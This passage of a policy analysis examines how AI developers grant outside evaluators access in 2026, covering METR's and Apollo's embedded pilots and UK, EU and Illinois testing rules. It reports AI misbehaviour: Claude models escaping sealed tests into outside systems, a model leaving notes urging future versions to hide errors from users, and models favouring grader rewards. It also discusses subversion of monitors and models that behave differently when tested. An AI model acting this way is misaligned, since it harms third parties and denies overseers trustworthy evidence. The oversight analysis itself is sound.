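| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can dispute the redactions publicly |
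| Third | Roughly an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is on the first tier. It had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and in October it was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

Anthropic says the trial period gives new reviewers time to learn how its models operate and to establish a working relationship. It also has good reason not to show its most sensitive material to a firm it barely knows. But Anthropic decides whether an evaluator passes the trial. A first-tier evaluator needs Anthropic's permission to publish criticism, and needs its goodwill to reach the tier where permission is no longer required. SecureBio is perhaps less likely than most to withhold criticism, since it told the public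 how little time it got with OpenAI's Astra. A newer firm with no reputation might find it much harder to speak out.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, not METR. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic plans for it to cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. When Anthropic named Accenture in September, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

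Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

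This plainly conflicts with the letter's first condition, which rules out other significant commercial business. Whether it conflicts with Anthropic's own standard is less clear. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, and Accenture is so large that it could probably lose Anthropic as a partner without much effect on its business. The letter's test is better here, because an evaluator can be reluctant to harm a profitable joint business without depending on the client. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for companies to use, it would undermine a product that its parent helps to sell to them.

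Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that an evaluator has to be independent and transparent, because its reports are of little use if the public doesn't believe them. Few would disagree with him, but his point doesn't answer the objection. Separate management and pay for the evaluation team, or publishing the contract, might reduce the conflict of interest, but Anthropic could avoid it by choosing another evaluator.

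### The METR arrangement against the letter

| Condition | What METR has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Control of its conclusions; no payment from Anthropic, though it accepts access and free use of models | Mostly met |
| Differing viewpoints | The highest tier to itself; SecureBio on a narrower task, Accenture at an early stage and Hugging Face in early talks | Partly met |
| Transparency | Publication without approval, openness about its access and terms, and a right to dispute redactions | Mostly met |
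| Protection from retaliation | Funding that does not come from Anthropic, but no reported safeguard against a lawsuit or loss of access | Weakly met |
| Access | Rough equality with Anthropic's risk assessment teams, apart from three categories | Mostly met |

METR's arrangement meets the evaluators' conditions fairly well, and much better than Anthropic's programme as a whole. SecureBio doesn't meet the first condition because it lacks editorial control, and Accenture doesn't meet it because of its commercial ties.

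Even METR's independence is open to argument. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standard for financial auditors, since accountants generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. That standard would disqualify much of a field in which a few hundred people know one another, but this is a reason to worry about the field and does not excuse METR. METR's best defence is its record, which includes a detailed and severe public critique of Anthropic's staff survey.

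On transparency, the letter requires a time limit on redactions and a direct line to Anthropic's board, but news reports of the terms mention neither. The line to the board could matter a great deal if METR found something urgent that it could not publish. The letter also lets companies redact to protect "critical interests in intellectual property", and Anthropic counts details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive. An arrangement could therefore satisfy the third condition and still leave the public with very little evidence.

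Two of the three excluded categories go beyond the fifth condition, which allows exceptions only for the data of customers and other third parties. Excluding privileged legal advice is normal and probably unavoidable, but excluding architecture is a real concession.

The fourth condition is the weakest. METR takes no money from Anthropic, so it has no fee to lose, but it does have to fear losing access. Gyges objected in September that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke, and the reported terms do not resolve this objection. Anthropic can apparently send its embedded evaluators home after a bad report. A large bank cannot do that to the examiners regulators place inside it, so the comparison with bank examiners in both Amodei's essay and the October announcement fails on this point. Anthropic acknowledged that the parallel was imperfect.

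### Whether six people are enough

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell argued that evaluators with employee-level access would have as much material to get through as an employee, including risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results. Six people who also have to design their own evaluations would spend most of their time keeping up. He had seen the same in security audits, where two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach and people then take the result as assurance about the rest. He thought the arrangement was better than none, but only a pilot unless Anthropic added evaluators as its models became more capable.

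Others in the security business were more enthusiastic. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told the same outlet that it was "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for".

Krell is right that six people cannot check everything, though they may not need to. METR's investigation at OpenAI involved three people on site for six days. Six people working full time match that in three days, and they can keep going. They can also choose where to look, which makes them more useful than a large team reading what the company selected. Team size matters most when METR reports no sign of a dangerous flaw, because readers then need to know how much of the company it examined. If it reports that it found one, the number of files it left unread makes no difference.

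The team will probably need AI systems to do much of the reading, as the investigators did at OpenAI. It will have more time than they did to check the results. But if it uses Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, it will face the same doubt about whether a model will report on copies of itself.

Anthropic's plan to bring in more evaluators would answer part of the objection, but only if those evaluators get roughly the same access as METR. In October, none of them had it.

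### METR's publications since the announcement

Between 20 October and 20 November, METR published three reports on Anthropic, along with the study of public models by Kinniment and colleagues. None of them came from the embedded team.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed nevertheless gives some idea of what deep access can achieve. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had estimated that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR used the company's own index of test results and arrived at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Some other internal information was much less useful. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times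 faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because a person can speed up without the company speeding up by the same amount.

It also shows how far the public may still have to rely on the evaluator. METR accepted that readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal, roughly as Cotra had warned in September. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report, whereas the embedded team's agreement limits redactions to narrow categories. Anthropic made the November redactions because the information might help a competitor, so whether the embedded team can publish more will depend on whether one of those categories covers such information.

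METR's inquiry into Claude may be a harder test. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and got into the systems of outside organisations. Tom's Guide reported in early October that METR was investigating, but none of the four publications contains the results. METR is again examining a developer whose models harmed third parties. After the last such case, it admitted that it had written with future invitations in mind, and this time it could also lose its six desks inside the company.

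## OpenAI's outside assessors and Apollo's objection to its access

While OpenAI was still negotiating with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, it dismissed three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

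The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI guards its models' internal designs closely, and within weeks it opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators identified this person as Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation, and suspected him of the leak. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

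OpenAI told the Journal that the employees it dismissed had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. A company that suspects a leak has good reason to investigate, and it can't check what employees told an outsider if their messages were automatically deleted. OpenAI would also find it hard to prove its case in public without describing the information it wanted to protect.

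The three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and never got a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that stop humans from reading a model's reasoning. He says he removed company secrets from it first, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal, and calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice". Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

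Wang's case seems different. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Both sides accept that messages went through a channel OpenAI had not approved, but they disagree about whether confidential information was sent that way. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what information OpenAI was referring to.

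### Staff who might speak to evaluators

The dismissals could make OpenAI's staff wary of evaluators even if the company was entirely in the right. If an evaluator asks about a gap in the monitoring of AI agents, an engineer may think it safest to say very little, knowing that OpenAI fired the person it had assigned to work with the last outside investigators but not exactly what he did wrong.

Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to third parties, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Korbak told the Journal much the same. Both have a grievance and are passing on what others told them, and OpenAI disputed Balesni's description. But their account is plausible, and a frightened employee is unlikely to contradict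 OpenAI in public.

Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff can talk to auditors. Such rules would also benefit OpenAI, because employees who know exactly what is secret can speak freely about everything else. People at OpenAI had disagreed about outsiders' access since the summer. During the Hugging Face investigation, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to be sure that outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

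### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with three evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) and with Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. OpenAI calls them "embedded assessors". The table combines OpenAI's announcement, as thezvi quotes it, with information from Apollo and news reports.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
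|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | How did a model misbehave in training, including in ways OpenAI missed? | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good, and do they cover enough? | What happens inside models as they train? |
| **Scope** | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is not settled | Alignment tests from post-training | Monitoring, debugging and improving training runs |
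| **Duration** | Four months | No figure | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No figure |
| **Access** | Selected models, checkpoints, code and training data; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models; the tests and their results; safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
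| **Staff to interview** | OpenAI chooses; Apollo can suggest names | Not specified | OpenAI approves them in advance | Not specified |
| **Publication** | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Findings, except about models used only inside OpenAI | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

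In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automated scorer rewards the attempts it marks as successful, which makes similar behaviour more likely. Developers usually do this during post-training, when they shape a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text.

METR and Apollo gained access that METR had lacked in August, when it couldn't examine how training had produced the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR can now study a whole training run and choose what to look for. Apollo can see which behaviour earned rewards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can also read the available reasoning and query versions of the model from different points in training. An outsider with only the finished model would have to guess at much of this.

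Transluce's publication terms are poor by comparison. OpenAI said that the first assessments would focus on models during training and internal use, but Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that the tests for such a model were worthless, it couldn't say so publicly, even though the people who most needed to know might be outside the company.

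Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but as thezvi notes, it seems a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Having declined, Goodfire is presumably not desperate to please OpenAI, but its owners still have a financial reason to keep OpenAI happy if it might make another offer. That incentive would matter more if Goodfire were vouching for OpenAI's models instead of improving them.

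### Apollo's four claims

Apollo had set out what it wanted to assess six weeks earlier, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It focused on whether a model ever tries to subvert its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. It argued that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence to continue developing frontier AI safely:

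1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that it has no propensity for subversion.
3. It never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the first, Apollo has to examine what training rewarded. UA.News reports that during OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An assessor would want to know whether training rewarded those notes, because the remedy might be quite different if they appeared for some other reason.

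To test the second claim, Apollo has to put the model in situations where it would gain from subversion. The third claim is about what happened when employees gave the model real work, so Apollo needs records of that work. For the fourth, Apollo might find or create examples of subversive reasoning and check whether the monitors catch them.

The first three claims partly depend on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable signs, a clean training record or a year of internal use without incident is much weaker evidence that it never did so. The first three claims could then all look true because the monitoring was bad.

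OpenAI's version of the second claim is slightly narrower than Apollo's. Apollo wanted the tests to support the conclusion that the model lacks a propensity for subversion, whereas OpenAI's claim is only that strong evaluations and red teaming "do not elicit subversion". A model that recognised every test and behaved perfectly would satisfy OpenAI's wording but could easily fail Apollo's. Apollo had refused to draw conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6 because of this problem, so it would presumably object to treating the two claims as equivalent, though OpenAI's wording may just be a shortened summary.

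### Attestation

Apollo cannot publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week while staff were using an unreleased model. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, and if it found one, it would no longer need to rely on the engineer's account. If it had no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that the company had declined to confirm something relevant to its third claim, but it could not reveal what the engineer had said.

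The rule has some justification. Employees misremember or know only part of what happened. Anthropic once gave METR a wrong assurance about its own training because of internal miscommunication, and one engineer's recollection could be just as wrong. An attestation also makes OpenAI answerable for the statement, since it could hardly blame an engineer's informal remark if the statement later proved false.

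But the rule works badly if the employee is telling the truth and OpenAI does not want to admit it. When Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns that someone has talked, and since it chooses whom Apollo can interview, it may be able to work out who. After the dismissals, an employee might reasonably decide not to take that risk. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to confirm true statements, but it doesn't protect the person who made them.

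Employees who are not on the approved list have even less privacy. NPR reported that if one of them approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. Being on the list offers some protection, because OpenAI can hardly fire someone just for a conversation it has authorised, and this is one of the clear rules Korbak wanted. But an employee worried about a problem in a team OpenAI had not selected would have to come to the company's attention before discussing it with Apollo.

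OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that the attestation process lets them use what they learn informally. How well this works depends on how often OpenAI agrees to such requests.

### Less than an employee's access

The access OpenAI announced in November was substantially less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Employees can talk to colleagues without an approved list, can read what they say on Slack, and normally stay longer than six weeks or four months. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors had access to internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

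thezvi makes a more basic criticism. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was one of the main reasons for placing evaluators inside companies. Apollo might find that a model had misbehaved during internal use, but it wasn't asked whether the managers who learned of it did what the company's safety policy required.

Balesni says he expected this. In his last week at OpenAI, he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements to their access, though Altman had already promised them far more. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and says nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor, and that calling the assessments "collaborations"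 showed their limited independence.

In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing required "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later Apollo accepted less, which is awkward for it, though it was open about this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work as only a step towards embedded evaluation, and Apollo treated its right to explain the limits publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential condition. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said before the December dispute that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

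Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, defended the agreements on X, writing that assessors would get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. According to ITPro, OpenAI also said that assessors could find failures it had not anticipated, and that the programme supported its commitments under September's voluntary White House Accord.

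Some people outside OpenAI agreed that it was a useful start. thezvi welcomed what he called credible partners and valuable investigations that OpenAI had accepted voluntarily, but insisted that they did not fulfil Altman's promise. Nathan Calvin, a commentator he quotes, thought METR's assignment looked extremely narrow, but considered the projects reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a first step towards broader ones.

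This assessment of the agreements seems right, though "first step" is generous because OpenAI has not committed to a second. OpenAI says it intends a longer assessment by Transluce and is discussing another with METR, but neither would give the assessors access close to an employee's. It also cited the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise, which made thezvi suspect that the company was retreating to an easier standard. Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, so it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that such access was impractical.

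### "One part of one model's training"

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted "the full scope of our assessment to be one part of one model's training." Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes his statement and the response from Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. Chen called it a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was disappointed to see Apollo try to sway its decisions before the talks had ended.

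A technical employee at OpenAI who posts as "roon" gave a different answer. He said the part in question was the full training run of a frontier model he called GPT-Next, according to Elbadil's Arabic news report *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026).

Chen's answer implies that more access might follow, and roon's that the access on offer was already considerable. The two answers are compatible, but neither identified a second model that Apollo could examine. Meinke and roon may have been describing the same access. "Training run" can mean all of a model's training or just one long stage of it, such as reinforcement learning, and someone who had worked on that stage might think of it as the whole run. This is a guess, but it would explain how both men could be sincere.

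Chen's phrase "initial access" doesn't explain the disagreement very well. In November, OpenAI had already divided Apollo's work into two stages and listed what it would provide for the first, including monitoring systems, the behaviour they had flagged, and "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural. If Meinke described the offer accurately, it was narrower than the first stage OpenAI had announced less than three weeks before.

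The agreement limited Apollo's access to agreed models and periods, and allowed OpenAI to withhold information that was technically infeasible to provide, risky for security or valuable as intellectual property. OpenAI had agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable, but words like "selected" and "relevant" gave it plenty of discretion, and Apollo could not easily hold it to a broader reading after signing. An appendix naming the models, dates and records Apollo would receive might have prevented much of this argument.

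Nightingale, Von Arx's nonprofit, has no part in the pilot but supported Apollo in a memo. It wrote that the access OpenAI was offering fell short of the November announcement, which had already fallen short of Altman's promise, and that this access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment." It warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. Von Arx had already criticised the programme in November, so her group was hardly neutral, and it is unclear how it learned what OpenAI was offering. But readers can check its argument about the four claims for themselves.

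OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, responded to the dispute on 3 December, telling Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. She did not address what Apollo could see. Transluce said that its own pilot did not offer access comparable to an employee's.

Chen may well be right that Meinke was trying to influence the negotiations. Even so, the statement was not improper, because Apollo had negotiated an agreement with OpenAI that let it tell the public about the limits on its work. Without the statement, readers would have gone on believing the November announcement until Apollo published its first report. Chen's reaction could make the next assessor more hesitant to use the same right.

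### Which claims Apollo could still assess

The amount of evidence available for Apollo's four claims depends on whose description of the access is correct.

| Claim | One part of one model's training (Meinke) | One frontier model's full training run (roon) | The first stage OpenAI announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Only for that part | Yes, for that model | Yes, for the selected models |
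| Strong tests do not elicit it | Only on checkpoints from that part | Yes, for that model, if Apollo can run the finished version | Yes, for the selected models |
| No attempts during internal use | No | No, unless OpenAI adds records of that use | Partly, if the flagged behaviour includes internal use |
| Monitoring would detect the reasoning | Only for monitoring of that part | Only for monitoring during training | Probably, for the monitors Apollo can examine |

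By Meinke's account, Apollo could not fully confirm any of the claims, even for a single model. It could inspect what one stage of training rewarded, but another stage might have taught the model to behave differently. Joint research by Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what their graders seem to reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. So a checkpoint from early in that process could look much safer than the final model.

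Under the broader description, Apollo could examine a frontier model's training from start to finish, and might then do serious work on the first two claims and some of the fourth. It could not assess the third under either description, because training records do not show how the model behaved when OpenAI's staff used it. A model in training may also have had little internal use to examine.

Narrow access and a small team both matter much less if Apollo finds a problem. If Apollo found that one part of one training run rewarded a model for hiding misbehaviour, that would disprove the first claim for that model. But if Apollo reported finding nothing wrong there, readers would learn very little about OpenAI's models in general.

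OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December, makes a similar point. It describes three kinds of evidence that OpenAI considers stronger together than any one alone: fixed sets of tests, observations of models in training and in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that models which often reasoned about being tested ignored warnings less often in real use than in comparable tests. It had expected the opposite, since a model would presumably behave best when it knows it is being checked. If test results can mislead in a direction OpenAI did not expect, an assessor without records of real use would have difficulty correcting for it.

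Apollo's access matters to OpenAI beyond the success of one pilot. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against government-led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations like Apollo. That argument is much weaker if Apollo cannot see enough to reach a conclusion.

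As of 5 December 2026, Apollo was still in talks with OpenAI, and there was no report that it had suspended its work or left. It still planned to publish its findings. If the scope stays narrow, Apollo's agreement allows it to state in each report which questions it could not assess.

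## Government testers and audit laws

Apollo could tell the public that its access was too narrow, but it could not make OpenAI widen it. A government tester can also be unable to compel access, even though it needs no money from AI companies and works for a state that can pass laws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes as the best-funded government agency of its kind, lost early access to some American models in September 2026 and had no legal means of getting it back.

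### The UK institute and American models

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but note that it can't legally compel companies to share models without new legislation. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs had already found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused access, contrary to an agreement made at a summit in November 2023.

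The government has been reluctant to say which developers give AISI access to their models. When an MP asked in January 2026 which had provided their latest models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In this respect the public knows less about AISI's access than about METR's or Apollo's, because both publish lists of their evaluations.

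The first refusal in September became public through the press. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners on 1 September, and the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this had not happened before with a major model. Anthropic gave no explanation at the time. It later said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. But Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and AISI could still test it.

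AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This answer is reasonable if the government mainly wants to know what AI can do, because one developer's best model is a fair guide to what the others will soon have. But testing Astra does not show whether Anthropic's safeguards work.

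Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request, but neither company did, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

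The stated reason makes some sense for Mythos 5.1, which few people could use. It makes much less sense for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had launched on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* lists Opus 5.5 among the models linked to the request. It is also unclear whether American officials prompted the Mythos 5.1 decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes it to a White House order, but Politico reported the request more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 was released.

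An AISI spokesperson said that it continued to work closely with the US government and with both companies, and that no country could deal with these risks alone. Narayan meanwhile lobbied Washington in private, and on 12 October he announced that AISI would again be able to test the latest models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The lobbying evidently worked, though METR and Apollo cannot call on an alliance between two governments as a minister can. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

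By December AISI was again publishing results on OpenAI's newest models. It reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. AISI ran the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, which a researcher with an ordinary account could not have done.

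Events in September showed that a developer can end voluntary access because it changes its mind or because another government tells it to. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote on X that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would deal with a reluctant developer, but it would be less effective if the White House were reluctant, because an American company caught between the two governments might not release the model in Britain.

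Americans may also be worse off if their government insists on testing models first. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If so, keeping a model from AISI removes the tester with more capacity.

### What the EU and Illinois require

The European Union has gone further than Britain. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has empowered the European Commission to request information, demand access to models and recall them. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, but they may choose another method, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, includes rules on outside evaluators.

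In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the audits start in 2028. The table uses the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Law firms' summaries of the enacted law match this version on the main terms, including the auditor's access (Wilson Sonsini) and the ban on financial interests (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

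| | EU Code, rules on outside evaluators | Illinois SB 315, audit section |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses** | The developer | The developer |
| **Who pays** | Not specified, but the evaluator must not depend on the developer financially | The developer may pay, but not according to the result; neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| **Guaranteed access** | "Adequate" access to the model, information, time and computing power | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents |
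| **Publication** | The developer's own summary of its risk assessment, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | A summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, within 30 days |
| **If the evaluator resigns** | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Under the Code, outside evaluators should test a model in addition to the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or already on the market when the Code appeared. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and must not create a materially different risk. A new flagship model would almost never qualify, so the exception mostly applies to smaller and cheaper models.

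The second, looser exception lets a developer go ahead without an outside evaluator if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. To count as qualified, an evaluator who needs commercially confidential information must have agreed to protect it. A developer could therefore offer confidentiality terms that no credible evaluator would accept, and then report that it had found nobody qualified. The exception itself does not rule this out, though the Commission might object.

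Under the Code, evaluators should get the model's internal activity, its output probabilities, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This can include white-box access, the deepest level in Charnock and colleagues' scale, but the developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary, and the evaluator may not know enough about the model to dispute that judgement.

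The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length of time for testing most risks with most methods. In September 2026, after the Commission's powers had begun, METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and SecureBio had four with GPT-6 Astra. A developer that relied on tests like these to satisfy the Code would need to justify the shorter time. The Code also forbids developers to store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without permission, which would stop them from preparing the next model for the same questions.

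The Illinois auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which requires it to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. thezvi complained that none of OpenAI's four pilots checked whether the company kept its own safety commitments, which an Illinois auditor would have to do. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether those commitments are any good, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

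An auditor in Illinois would be entitled to compare the private and public versions of a developer's documents. METR could do this with Anthropic's August risk report only because Anthropic agreed, and METR found that the public version understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. However, the Illinois law guarantees access only to "materials" and does not specifically mention running the models or interviewing staff. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, without taking notes or copies.

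After the audit, the developer can redact trade secrets from the report but must describe what it removed and why. The engrossed bill allows these redactions even in the copy that the state's attorney general requests. Another part of the bill mentions unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, so officials may have some other way to get one, but the bill does not give them a clear right to it. If they have to rely on the redacted copy, they could know less than the auditor and little more than the public.

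METR had to assume that the answers on its assurance checklists were true. Illinois law might also make it illegal for a developer to mislead an auditor about catastrophic risk, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements on the subject and does not limit this to public statements. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably protect an honest mistake like Anthropic's wrong answer about its training.

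Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, which reach $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The maximum fine is about 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers, so being caught would probably do more harm than the fine itself.

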